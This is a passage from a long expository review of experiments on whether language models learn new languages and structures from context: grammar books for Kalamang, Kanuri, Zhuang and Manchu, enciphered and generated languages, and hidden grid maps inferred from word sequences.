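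The explanations did not help Gemini label word parts either. It labelled 45.4% correctly with the examples, 40.1% with the whole book, and 21.0% with the explanations alone. The researchers then replaced the explanations with a list of features from Grambank, a database that describes languages in standard terms. One entry records that Kalamang has no definite or specific articles. With this list and the examples, Gemini labelled 46.1% correctly, slightly more than any of the five systems that researchers had trained for glossing. The list and the examples also helped it pick out the real sentence up to 3 percentage points more often than the examples alone, and up to 8 points more often than the whole book.

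These gains are modest, and the glossing test had only 97 sentences. No prompt made the model good at detecting when two neighbouring words had been swapped, which it does almost perfectly in English. Still, the results suggest that the form of grammatical information matters, such as whether a point takes one line in a feature list or may take several pages in a grammar.

### Objections to the split

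Splitting the book into explanations and examples leaves the explanations incomplete. The paragraph about *lenget*, for instance, refers to examples that are no longer there, so the low score for explanations alone partly reflects the missing text. But the explanations still give the meanings of many Kalamang words, including those for "village" and "villager", and these meanings probably account for much of the score that the explanations did achieve. Comparing the whole book with the examples alone avoids the problem of missing examples, and that comparison showed little or no benefit from the explanations.

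The Kalamang test set is also small and easy. Aycock and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,012 standard test sentences in Nepali and Guarani, low-resource languages that Gemini had probably seen in training. The scores for Nepali barely changed. Translating into Guarani, Gemini scored 26.6 without help, 25.8 with the examples from a grammar, 22.2 with the whole grammar and 19.3 with the explanations alone. The larger test showed no benefit from the grammars, although the model had less to learn in these languages.

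The model may also have seen the Kalamang test sentences in training, because they have been online since November 2020 as part of a dictionary. But its score of 11.0 without any material suggests that it had learned little from them.

Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, and a more capable one might benefit from the explanations. Shaw and colleagues ran part of the comparison in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When translating into Kalamang, it scored a chrF of 17.4 with no material, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with parallel sentences and 58.2 with both. Adding the grammar to the sentences raised the score by 1.5 points, about half a standard deviation. (The 44.7 is not comparable with Aycock and colleagues' result for explanations alone, because the metrics differ and the grammar may still have included its examples.) Nobody appears to have published results that fully separate explanations from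 examples for the leading models of 2026, so we don't know whether they make better use of a grammar.

### Kanuri and the judgement of native speakers

Shaw and colleagues' main experiment used Kanuri, a language with little text online despite having about 9.7 million speakers in Nigeria and neighbouring countries. They scanned a 373-page grammar and corrected the text by hand. They then wrote new English sentences, some based on words from a Kanuri dictionary and others on terms from humanitarian aid. They used the aid sentences to test the plausible idea that explanations become useful when a text covers different subjects from the examples.

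GPT-4.1 translated about 100 sentences of each type twice, once with a dictionary and the whole grammar, and once with the dictionary and only 2,001 parallel sentences from the grammar. The grammar's explanations did not help even with the aid sentences, which scored a chrF of 23.4 with the whole grammar and 24.3 with only the parallel sentences and dictionary.

Native speakers then judged which sounded more natural, the machine translation or a native speaker's version, without seeing the English. To compare meaning, native speakers translated both versions back into English, and an English speaker picked the one closer to the original. A score of 100 means judges chose the machine's version as often as the native speaker's. For meaning, the best score was 35, so judges preferred the machine's version in about 18% of pairs. For naturalness, no score exceeded 16. One English sentence advised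 people to keep away from anyone shouting in public. After the model translated it and a native speaker translated the result back, it was about keeping people informed of where meetings take place.

A linguist without significant knowledge of Kanuri also translated the 102 dictionary sentences with the grammar and the dictionary. He analysed each English sentence, looked up the words and revised his draft to fit the relevant sections of the grammar. He scored 27 for meaning, compared with 29 for the model with parallel sentences and 21 for the model with the whole grammar. These differences are within the margin of error, and one linguist is a small sample. Still, his result weakens the case that Gemini's trouble with explanations reveals a limit peculiar to frozen models, because a trained person with the same book did no better than the model with only parallel sentences. Part of the problem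 may be that grammars describe a language for specialists and do not teach people to use it.

The Kanuri scores are also far below those for Kalamang. Shaw and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the difficulty of the test sentences. The same model reached a chrF of up to 33 on simple sentences from a Kanuri language course, so high scores on Kalamang may partly reflect an easy test.

### Supplying the right rule for Zhuang

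To translate with a whole grammar book, a reader must find the relevant rule and then apply it. In *Read it in Two Steps*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied these steps separately, using Zhuang, a language of China that the tested models had little proficiency in. They collected 109 short rules from two textbooks and 608 phrases and sentences that each require a particular rule. One rule states that an adjective follows its noun, so "yellow hair" is *byoem henj*, literally "hair yellow". The researchers supplied the meaning of every Zhuang word in the prompt, so explanations of the rules could give little extra help by mentioning useful vocabulary.

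The table gives the chrF++ scores of Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, for translation between Zhuang and Chinese.

| Material besides the word meanings | Into Chinese | Into Zhuang |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 28.3 | 49.1 |
| A random rule | 29.0 | 49.3 |
| All 109 rules | 42.6 | 64.2 |
| The right rule | 50.5 | 78.7 |
| Two examples of the right rule | 61.3 | 80.1 |
| The right rule and two examples | 68.0 | 91.0 |

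The right rule raised the score by 22 points for translation into Chinese and almost 30 for translation into Zhuang, while a random rule had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model was using the rule's content. Two well-chosen examples helped more than the rule, in line with the Kalamang results, but adding the rule to the examples added another 7 to 11 points, so explanations can contribute something that a few examples do not.

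The model had much more difficulty finding the right rule. When Zhang and colleagues showed it all 109 rules and asked which ones a sentence needed, it found the right one about half the time, although the whole set is only about 4,000 tokens long. When they asked about each rule separately, it found 85–89% of the needed rules. The same change raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 3–5% to 55–68%. A full grammar is many times longer, so the difficulty of finding the right rule probably explains much of why its explanations add so little.

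Long rules were also harder to apply. When given the right rule for translating into Chinese, the model scored 65.6 on easy rules and 34.6 on hard ones, which involve about two operations on average, such as adding an ending and moving a word. Zhang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite each rule as short, program-like code, which raised the score on hard rules to 48.6. The code added no grammatical information, but it set out the steps in order, so GPT-4o had already partly turned the description into a procedure.

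The researchers checked part of this on Kalamang, again with word meanings in the prompt. The right passage of the grammar raised the score from 34.6 to 39.2 for translation into English and from 63.8 to 67.3 for translation into Kalamang. These gains are much smaller than those for Zhuang. The Kalamang sentences typically need several rules at once, and the researchers could match each sentence only with the passage it illustrates.

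### Working through the grammar step by step

Models now often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which should help with a task like this. In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the use of written analyses in translating Xibe (north-west China) and Chintang (Nepal) into English. They started with sentences in which annotators had marked each word's grammatical role and its relation to the other words. From each sentence, a program generated a guide that began with the smallest phrases, stated how their words fit together, quoted any relevant rule and left blanks for the meanings. The model filled in the blanks and then translated the sentence.

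The researchers compared the guide with a prompt that contained the same dictionary entries and a plain list of the same rules. With the guide, the chrF of Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model from 2026, rose from 31.6 to 36.5 for Chintang. A second model rated the translations for meaning on a scale from 0 to 100, and the rating rose from 43 to 65. The gains for Xibe were smaller, with chrF rising from 35.9 to 37.4 and the rating from 60 to 63. Most of the other models also improved, but the smallest had mixed results.

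Pei and colleagues describe the two prompts as containing the same linguistic information, but the guide also specifies which words belong together in that sentence. Working this out is a large part of understanding an unfamiliar language, and the annotators had already done it. The results therefore show that a model can follow a correct analysis, but not that it can produce one.

The researchers also tried to teach models to write the analyses themselves by training them on completed guides. The models soon reproduced the format, but they often linked the wrong words or chose the wrong sense of a word with several meanings. Their translations improved only slightly and inconsistently, and further training that rewarded good translations changed little.

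### Matching words and learning a grammar

A model can do fairly well on the Kalamang test by matching words. It finds a Kalamang word in a list or an example, replaces it with the English equivalent, and uses its knowledge of English to arrange the result into a plausible sentence. Among the four grades of novelty, this counts as acquiring new labels. The individual translations that Aycock and colleagues read are consistent with this. Given "He has a kidney-disease" in Kalamang, Gemini produced "He is sick" from the examples and "He/She is not sick" from the whole book.

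The Zhuang experiment is better evidence that a model can learn some grammar from its context. The model applied a rule to sentences that the prompt did not show, which is the first of the four tests for having a concept. It also combined rules with some success. When translating into Zhuang 96 sentences that each needed two rules, Qwen scored 47.9 with the word meanings but neither rule, 64.0 with one rule and 73.9 with both.

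The rules themselves are at most new combinations of familiar concepts. Any large language model already has the concepts in "the adjective follows the noun", and French and Spanish normally use the same order, so a model may only be putting new words into a familiar pattern. Visser's grammar also describes Kalamang using terms such as "object" and "postposition", which linguists use for hundreds of other languages. A stricter test would need a rule with no counterpart in the training text, and it is hard to be sure that any rule in a natural language meets that condition.

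## Translating invented and enciphered languages

Nobody knows exactly which languages and grammars a large model's training data included, so a test on a real language always leaves some doubt about what the model learned from the context. Researchers can remove much of that doubt by making the language themselves. They can encipher a real language by replacing its letters according to a secret key, then present the result to the model as a new language. They can also have a program generate both the words and the rules from a formal grammar.

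An enciphered language keeps the irregular plurals, idioms and ambiguous words of the original, and researchers can use the original's dictionaries, software and native speakers. A generated language is much simpler, but its grammar is complete and gives each sentence a definite translation. Researchers can therefore count correct answers instead of relying on chrF, and change one property of the language at a time.

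### How a cipher disguises a language

*RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) enciphers a language by shuffling its consonants among themselves and its vowels among themselves. The Spanish for "This is an example sentence", *Esta es una frase de ejemplo*, becomes *Okjí ok áfí plíko yo osoñztó* in a language called Serra. The dictionary, the examples and the test passages all use the same key, so *es* is always *ok*, and words that shared an ending in Spanish still share one. When the model writes Serra, software turns it back into Spanish for a Spanish speaker to judge.

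This method only works if the model cannot undo the cipher. Bafna and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to guess the hidden language, work out the cipher, recover the original text and translate it. It consistently mistook disguised Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French for English, and its recovered texts had almost nothing in common with the originals. In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) used a harder cipher that replaces some letters with pairs of letters, and found that GPT-4o, o1-preview and Gemini 1.5 Pro could not read it. Newer models might do better, especially with a lot of text and time to reason.

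### Manchu with shifted letters

In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate 337 sentences into English from Manchu, a critically endangered language of north-east China. They added one kind of material at a time. The last column of the table shows how close the translations are in meaning to the reference translations, with a maximum score of 100, based on numerical representations of the sentences.

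| Material in the context | chrF | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.9 | 34.2 |
| Dictionary entries | 32.7 | 61.1 |
| Also ten similar parallel sentences | 33.7 | 61.4 |
| Also grammar excerpts | 33.8 | 60.4 |
| Also instructions to analyse the sentence in writing | 33.4 | 59.0 |

The grammar excerpts made almost no difference, even though the researchers had selected the ones relevant to each sentence. Difficulty finding the right rule in a long book therefore cannot explain this result. However, the dictionary material already explained the Manchu suffixes, which are a large part of the grammar. A reader who knows what each stem and suffix means may need little else to produce a sensible English sentence.

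Pei and colleagues then replaced every vowel with the next vowel and every consonant with the next consonant, so that *amban* became *encep*. Scores tended to be slightly lower for every model. The drop was most noticeable for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that may have seen more Manchu in training. Most of the models' success therefore seems to come from the context. The researchers left the grammar excerpts out of this test because they mixed Manchu with English, so the results don't cover grammar. The cipher is also weak. Marmonier and colleagues cite evidence that some models can decode simple letter shifts, in which case the drop would understate how much the models relied on prior knowledge of Manchu.

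### Grammar lessons in disguised French and Latin

Marmonier and colleagues designed their experiment to measure separately what a model learns from explanations and what it learns from examples. They chose 14 grammatical phenomena, ten from French and four from Latin, and wrote 100 test items for each. The easiest phenomenon is the plural of a noun, as in *les coraux*, "the corals". One of the hardest appears in the French for "the broken crosses that we buried", where both "broken" and "buried" must agree with "crosses". They gave every item its own cipher. In half of the French items, they also reversed the order of all the letters, which turns suffixes into prefixes, and rewrote the grammar to match.

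The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It always received dictionary entries for the words it needed. In some runs it also received the translated examples from the relevant grammar excerpt, and in others the full excerpt, with both examples and explanations. The table shows the percentage of translations that matched the reference exactly. (The researchers gave half marks when the only mistake was a misplaced French adjective, and accepted any word order for Latin.)

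| Material in the context | Into English | Into English, with written reasoning | Into the disguised language | Into the disguised language, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary entries | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Entries and examples | 14.4 | 22.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Entries, examples and explanations | 31.2 | 32.4 | 5.9 | 9.5 |

Adding explanations to the examples more than doubled the model's accuracy in translating into English when it answered directly, and raised it by almost 10 percentage points when it reasoned in writing. The effect was largest for noun plurals. When the model translated these into the disguised language with written reasoning, adding explanations raised its accuracy from 15% to 66%.

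The benefit disappeared quickly as the phenomena became more complex. With explanations and written reasoning, the model got 31% right when a plural noun came with a masculine adjective, but only 3% when the adjective was feminine. The dictionary listed adjectives in the masculine, so the feminine items needed one more conversion. The model got none of the feminine items right when they also contained a verb. Explanations didn't help with the Latin phenomena either. When the model translated these into English with written reasoning, it averaged 16% with examples alone and 13% with explanations added.

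One weakness of the experiment is that the French and Latin grammars came from English Wikipedia with few changes. GPT-4o-mini was very probably trained on those pages, so the cipher hid the word forms but not the description of the grammar. A model that recognised the description could have used what it had already learned about French.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers trained the model on worked solutions to the French phenomena, with a new cipher each time. Its average score for translating into the disguised language rose from 9.5% to 62.9%, but its Latin scores stayed at or near zero. The training seems to have taught it to handle disguised French grammar rather than to learn from grammars in general.

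### Ten languages and a severe grading scale

Bafna and colleagues tested a newer model on longer and more natural text. They disguised ten languages, including German, Turkish, Hindi, Telugu and Vietnamese, and had GPT-5.1 translate 100 passages per language into and out of English. In the fullest condition, the context included word meanings, three similar passages with translations, grammatical labels for each word, and a short profile of the language's syntax. Only 11.9% of the translations into English, and 1% of those out of English, scored above the lowest possible grade.

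The scale is very harsh, so these figures don't necessarily mean near-total failure. It comes from *GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023), in which a language model lists the errors in a translation and rates each one. A critical error prevents the reader from understanding the text, a major error disrupts the flow but leaves the meaning clear, and a minor error does neither. Bafna and colleagues count 25 points for a critical error, 10 for a major one and 5 for a minor one, and the worst possible score is 25. A paragraph with one incomprehensible clause or five minor errors therefore scores the same as gibberish. Kocmi and Federmann describe a closely related method with weights of 25, 5 and 1, under which it would take 25 minor errors to reach the same total.

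The automatic judge was also sometimes too strict, counting small differences in style as errors. But the researchers, who between them speak the languages they checked, read samples of the output and agreed that the translations were unusable.

The model learned something from the materials. Its translations into English averaged 42 chrF with the fullest materials, compared with 26 when it saw only the disguised text and 61 when it translated the undisguised originals. On this rough measure, the materials closed almost half of the gap between disguised and undisguised text.

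Many of the errors came from translating word by word. "In other words" became the disguised French for "inside other words", and "firm famous for sausage" became "farm celebrity for sausage" because the dictionary supplied the wrong sense of "firm". The model also made grammatical errors, even though the syntax profile stated rules such as whether adjectives come before or after nouns. It followed these rules in short, simple phrases, but in longer passages it often failed to apply them to phrases that were just as simple. Tables of verb endings had a similarly uneven effect.

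Bafna and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1 to reply with only the translation, and they list written reasoning among the methods they did not explore. Their results may therefore understate how well the model could have translated with the same materials.

### A grammar that generates two languages at once

*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) removes idioms, ambiguity and gaps in the dictionary. A *context-free grammar* is a set of rules for replacing symbols. The process starts with the symbol S, for "sentence", and continues until only words are left. In a *synchronous* grammar, each rule has two replacements, one for each language, so the same choices of rules produce a sentence and its translation.

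The paper includes a small grammar for English and Japanese. NP stands for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase and VB for verb.

1. S → ⟨NP VP, NP VP⟩
2. VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩
3. NP → ⟨I, watashi wa⟩
4. NP → ⟨the box, hako wo⟩
5. VB → ⟨open, akemasu⟩

The following steps produce "I open the box" and its Japanese translation.

| Rule applied | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NP VP | NP VP |
| 3 | I VP | watashi wa VP |
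| 2 | I VB NP | watashi wa NP VB |
| 5 | I open NP | watashi wa NP akemasu |
| 4 | I open the box | watashi wa hako wo akemasu |

Word order differs only in Rule 2, where the Japanese verb follows its object. To translate a sentence, a reader works out which rules produced it and then applies the other half of each rule.

The test grammars work the same way, but a program made up all the words. In one prompt, the model has to translate *sirlob rofxew livhuj*. The grammar pairs the names *sirlob* and *livhuj* with *zatpuj* and *vacfaq*, and the verb *rofxew* with *tuvrol*. The first language puts the subject first, then the verb, then the object. The second language reverses that order, so the answer is *vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj*. The model receives the grammar and the sentence but no example translations, and it may reason in writing before it answers.

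### Larger grammars and longer sentences

The table shows how well two OpenAI models from 2025 translated as the grammar grew. A translation counts as correct only if every word is right and in the right place.

| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5, correct | GPT-5, chrF++ | GPT-5-mini, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7% | 99.8 | 97.5% |
| 117 | 97.9% | 99.8 | 94.6% |
| 837 | 91.2% | 99.2 | 57.5% |
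| 4,037 | 75.0% | 97.0 | 8.3% |
| 8,037 | 48.7% | 90.9 | 1.3% |

GPT-5 translated nearly all sentences correctly with small grammars but fewer than half with the largest one. Across all grammar sizes, its accuracy also fell with sentence length, from 95% for sentences of around 5 words to 73% for those of around 36.

The chrF++ column shows that GPT-5 scored 90.9 out of 100 with the largest grammar, even though more than half of its translations contained an error. Translations with high chrF++ scores in studies of real languages may therefore also contain many errors.

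The steepness of the decline is less certain. In a separate experiment with the same two word orders and 8,026 rules, GPT-5 got only 21% of the sentences right. GPT-5 also dates from August 2025, and newer models may stay accurate with larger grammars, just as GPT-5 did much better than GPT-5-mini.

A larger "grammar size" may reflect only a larger vocabulary. The 57-rule grammar that Petty and colleagues print in full has 26 rules for building phrases and 31 vocabulary entries. The sizes of the larger grammars match what one would get by keeping those phrase rules and adding only nouns, names, verbs and adjectives. If the researchers built them this way, an 8,037-rule grammar has no more rules for building phrases than a 57-rule one.

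### Word order, agreement and script

Changing the word order made little difference to GPT-5. With 46 rules, it got 99.6% of sentences right when both languages used subject-verb-object order, as English does. It got 98.3% right when the second language used object-verb-subject order, which is found in fewer than 1% of the world's languages. This result helps address a possibility that the studies of natural languages left open, that a model might succeed by fitting new words into a familiar pattern.

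GPT-5-mini got 100% of sentences right when the word orders matched and 96.3% when the second language used the rare object-first order. GPT-5-nano, the smallest in the series, fell from 89% to 8%. It still chose the right set of words about 80% of the time, so its main difficulty was putting them in order.

GPT-5 translated much less accurately when either language had subject-verb agreement. In one of the invented languages, the verb *tor* becomes *torik* after the word for "I" and *toron* after the word for "they". With 25 rules, GPT-5 got 99.6% of sentences right when neither language had such endings, but only 40–45% when one or both did. With the largest grammars, translating from a language without agreement into one with it was hardest.

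Some of this drop may come from the test itself. To translate into a language without agreement, the model only has to leave the ending off, which should be easy with 25 rules. In the opposite direction, the researchers accepted any form of the right verb, so wrong endings cannot explain the failures. In their published tables, GPT-5 and the weaker GPT-5-mini also have identical accuracy at the four smallest grammar sizes when only the first language has agreement. The effect of agreement is therefore less certain than the effects of grammar size and sentence length.

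Performance also depended on the writing system, even when the grammar was the same. GPT-5 did best when the second language used the Latin alphabet, moderately worse with Cyrillic and worse still with Hebrew. When the Hebrew included vowel marks, GPT-5 got no sentences exactly right, whatever the size of the grammar. In one Cyrillic error, a letter from an Indian script appeared in the middle of a word. Petty and colleagues suggest that models tend to produce character sequences that resemble those in their training text, even when the prompt contains the exact word they need.

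### Understanding rules and applying them reliably

Earlier work on Kalamang by Aycock and colleagues found that a grammar's explanations added little to its examples. The newer experiments show that models can use rules, so the Kalamang result must have another cause. GPT-5 translated almost perfectly from small grammars without any examples, and even GPT-4o-mini benefited from explanations of simple phenomena when it had the right excerpt and dictionary entries.

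A synchronous grammar is closer to a computer program than to a textbook. It covers every case, pairs every word with exactly one counterpart (unless one language marks agreement) and leaves nothing to interpret. Petty and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on one part of the task, carrying out clear rules. Their results do not show that models can learn well from ordinary grammar books, and are compatible with the Manchu result, in which relevant excerpts of ordinary prose hardly helped.

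Most of GPT-5's errors seem to come from applying many rules unreliably rather than from misunderstanding them. With the largest grammar, about six out of seven incorrect translations contained a wrong, missing or extra word, and the rest had only word-order mistakes. Common errors were choosing the wrong word from the second language's vocabulary, leaving a word untranslated and leaving one out. A model that had misunderstood the rules of syntax would more often produce the right words in the wrong order, as GPT-5-nano did.

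Small error rates also add up quickly when every word has to be right. If a model gets each word right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a whole sentence of *n* words right with probability *p*ⁿ. GPT-5's 95% accuracy on sentences of about 5.5 words implies a *p* of 99.1%, which predicts 71% accuracy on sentences of about 36.5 words, close to the actual 73%. The fit is only approximate, since GPT-5 scored 75% on sentences of about 20 words, where the formula predicts 83%. Even so, a model can apply the rules correctly to almost every word and still get about a quarter of its long sentences wrong.

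GPT-4o-mini's results are harder to interpret. The model could form a plural by following an explanation but failed when it had to make a feminine form first. It may have failed to combine the steps, or it may never have understood the rule for feminine forms, and exact-match scores can't distinguish between the two. A better experiment would test each step separately and then the combination, using the same words.

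### New labels for old meanings

A cipher changes how words look but not what they mean. A model that learns the Serra word for "brother" already has the concept, so it gains only a new label, the least demanding of the four grades of novelty. The grammatical categories are not new either. Enciphered French still has the plurals, genders and tenses of French, and the prompts describe them in standard English terms.

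The words that Petty and colleagues generated have no meanings. *Rofxew* is a verb only in the sense that certain rules allow it in certain positions. GPT-5 still had to process new sentences using a procedure it had never seen in that form. The procedure is built from familiar operations, such as looking up a word and swapping two phrases, so it counts at most as a new composite.

A model may reason less well with new labels than with English words, even when it can translate them. Bafna and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 multiple-choice questions in the disguised languages. It did best when it first translated each question into English and then answered the translation, although it had the same language materials when it answered directly.

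An invented language could test whether a model learns more than new labels if its words marked distinctions that no known language makes. For example, it might have a verb ending for events that the speaker heard about from someone younger. The category would still be a composite of existing concepts, since English can define it in one sentence, but a model could not use the ending correctly by finding an equivalent word. The model would have to work out from each story who told whom and which of them was older.

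## Learning a hidden map from a sequence of words

Unlike a grammar book, which states its rules, the material in another group of experiments is only a sequence of words that follows some hidden structure. The experiments test whether the model picks up that structure. Most use a design from *ICLR* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), whose title abbreviates "in-context learning of representations". The researchers placed common words at random on a grid, such as this one.

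| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | apple | bird | car | egg |
| Row 2 | house | milk | plane | opera |
| Row 3 | box | sand | sun | mango |
| Row 4 | rock | math | code | phone |

A program starts at one word on the grid and keeps moving to a random neighbour above, below, left or right, writing down each word it reaches. The walk might begin *apple, bird, milk, house, box, sand, milk*. A model reads the walk without seeing the grid and predicts the next word. Its score is the total probability it gives to valid next words, which after *sand* are *milk*, *box*, *sun* and *math*. Guessing evenly among the 16 words would score about 19%. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and the score reached about 90% after roughly 1,000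 words.

Park and colleagues then averaged the model's hidden states over each word's recent occurrences and plotted these averages along the two directions in which they differed most. As the walk got longer, the plot for the later layers came to look like the grid, with neighbouring words side by side. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports a related trend on a 6-by-6 grid, where a model's preference for neighbours over other words grew as the walk lengthened from 64 to 1,024 tokens.

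In another version, Park and colleagues took words that already had an order, the days of the week, arranged them in a scrambled ring, and showed the model pairs of neighbours. The usual weekly order still dominated the hidden states, and the scrambled ring appeared only in the third and fourth strongest directions. The model's predictions still shifted from the weekly order to the scrambled ring once it had seen enough pairs.

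Even a model that fully learned such a map would gain only a modest kind of concept. Each word becomes a label for a position on a grid or ring, and these structures are already familiar to the model, so "the place between *bird* and *sand*" is at most a new combination of existing concepts.

### Measuring how well hidden states match the map

Park and colleagues measured the match with a quantity called *Dirichlet energy*. Let hᵢ be the average hidden state of word i, and let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the map and 0 otherwise. Then

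E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

The energy falls as neighbours move closer together. It also falls if all the hidden states shrink towards one point, which would say nothing about the map. Lepori and colleagues, whose definition of inert representations came up earlier, therefore divide it by the same sum over all pairs of words:

E_norm = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

In a map with only three words in a row, *apple*, *bird* and *car*, two of the three pairs are neighbours. If the words' hidden states start equally far apart, with a squared distance of 2 between each pair, the normalised energy is (2 + 2) / (2 + 2 + 2) = 0.67. If the states then move to positions 0, 1 and 2 on a straight line, the energy drops to (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 4) = 0.33. On the 4-by-4 grid, 24 of the 120 pairs are neighbours, so states all equally far apart would give 0.20. A perfect flat grid would give 0.04.

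In Park and colleagues' experiments, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply. They concluded that the model first learns the structure of the map and that this allows it to predict well.

### Copying as a rival explanation

Arditi offers a simpler explanation, based on a well-known mechanism called an *induction circuit*. It uses two kinds of attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry out attention separately. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's hidden state. Induction heads use this information to find which word followed the current one earlier in the text, and make the model more likely to predict it again. If *bird* once followed *apple*, the circuit raises the probability of *bird* when *apple* reappears. Every step of the walk joins two neighbours, so a copied step is always valid.

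Park and colleagues considered copying as an explanation. They calculated how accurate a model would be if it needed to see a word only once or twice to succeed, but Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then quickly. This rules out a perfect copier, but a model that copies unreliably and improves with repetition could still produce such a curve.

Arditi tested the explanation by switching off attention heads in Llama.

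| Heads switched off | Score after a long walk | Grid visible in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 90% | Yes |
| 32 random heads | about 85% | Not reported |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 40% | Yes |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 30% | No |

With the induction heads off, the model's hidden states still contained the grid, but the model predicted poorly, so having the map there is not enough for the task.

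The previous-token heads may even produce the grid as a by-product. The word before *bird* in a walk is always one of its neighbours, so the average hidden state for *bird* ends up containing a mixture of them. Arditi imitated this by giving each of the 16 words a random vector eᵢ and adding the average of its neighbours' vectors once:

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i

The plot was shapeless before this step and showed a clear grid after it. The three-word map shows why. Call the starting vectors a, b and c, and suppose again that they are equally far apart. After mixing, they become

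- *apple*: a + b
- *bird*: b + (a + c) / 2
- *car*: c + b

The new vector for *bird* is halfway between the other two, so the three words now lie on a straight line in the right order. If a, b and c are also at right angles to one another, the normalised energy falls from 0.67 to 0.33. This calculation only averages neighbours, and no step in it computes the shape of the map.

Arditi acknowledges that the toy model doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, even though previous-token heads are active from the start of the text. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) offers a theory in which the hidden states converge gradually, both along the context and from layer to layer. This might account for the delay.

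There is also evidence that the map affects predictions. Park and colleagues edited the last word's hidden state to move it to another word's position in the plot. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the edit. An informal replication, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026), removed three directions that held most of the map. The score fell from 89% to 70%, while removing three random directions had no effect. Switching off 32 copying heads reduced the score to 28%, and removing the map directions as well reduced it to 20%, almost the level of guessing. However, the same directions probably carry information about which word came before, which copying needs, so these results show that the directions matter but not that the model uses them as a map.

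Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying and inferred structure operate in parallel. They took the hidden state of the last word in a grid walk and inserted it while Llama was reading a walk around a ring. When they did this in the late layers, the model favoured the word's grid neighbours, including some that had never appeared next to it in the ring walk. But the inserted state may already have contained a prediction copied from the grid walk, which was 1,400 tokens long and would have included each of the 24 connections about 58 times on average.

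Copying can therefore explain most of the success at continuing a walk, and averaging can explain much of the geometry. To find out whether a model has a usable map, researchers need to test it on a task that it can't solve by copying a step.

### Delaying the prediction

Lepori and colleagues first made a small change to the original task. They tested four open models: three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2. In one condition, the walk was at the start of the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, with an instruction to predict the next word. In this second condition, a few formatting tokens separated the last word of the walk from the answer.

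The models reliably continued the walk in the first condition but did much worse in the second, and extending the context to 1,500 tokens did not help. Their hidden states matched the map about equally well in both conditions. By Lepori and colleagues' definition, the map was largely inert in the second condition, because it was present in the hidden states but did little to produce the answer.

The copying explanation fits this result well. An induction circuit looks up the token the model is currently processing. After the delay, that token is a formatting marker that never occurred in the walk, so the model would first have to retrieve the last word of the walk.

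### Inferring a rule such as "two steps down"

In the second task, *adaptive world modelling*, the walk is followed by pairs of words that follow a rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new word. This requires more than a delayed copy. On the grid above, the pairs for "two steps down" might include *apple* → *box* and *car* → *sun*, and the model might have to answer *sand* when given *bird*. The prompt gives pairs because rotating or flipping the grid leaves the sequence of words unchanged, so "down" has no fixed meaning.

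A patient reader can solve this from a list of which words appear next to each other. Words two steps apart in a straight line share exactly one neighbour, while words that touch diagonally share two. Only *sand* and *egg* share exactly one neighbour with *bird*. Since *bird* lies between *apple* and *car*, its partner should lie between *box* and *sun*, which leaves *sand*.

Lepori and colleagues gave the models ten pairs in most versions, but only six for this rule on the 4-by-4 grid, where only eight pairs exist. They ran each version with 1,000 different placements of the words. All four models performed poorly, with their better results, about 40%, coming on the 4-by-4 grid with the one-step and two-step rules.

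Guessing can come close to that figure. For a one-step rule, a model can pick any word it saw next to the query word. Twelve words on the 4-by-4 grid have a word below them, and each has two, three or four neighbours, so this guess is right 33.3% of the time on average. It is right 31.2% of the time on the 5-by-5 grid, 53.3% on a line of 16 words and 52.1% on a line of 25.

Models can't solve the two-step rule by copying a neighbour, but they can narrow down the answer by elimination. The six pairs use 12 of the 16 words and the query is a thirteenth, leaving three possible answers. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) point out in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that guessing among these three gives 33.3% accuracy. An accuracy of 40% is therefore weak evidence that the models used the map at all.

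Lepori and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they could not work out the rule from the examples by adding each word's coordinates to the prompt. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4-by-4 grid with one-step and two-step rules. These models could evidently infer the rule when they had a written map, so most of their difficulty lay in forming the map from the walk or in using it.

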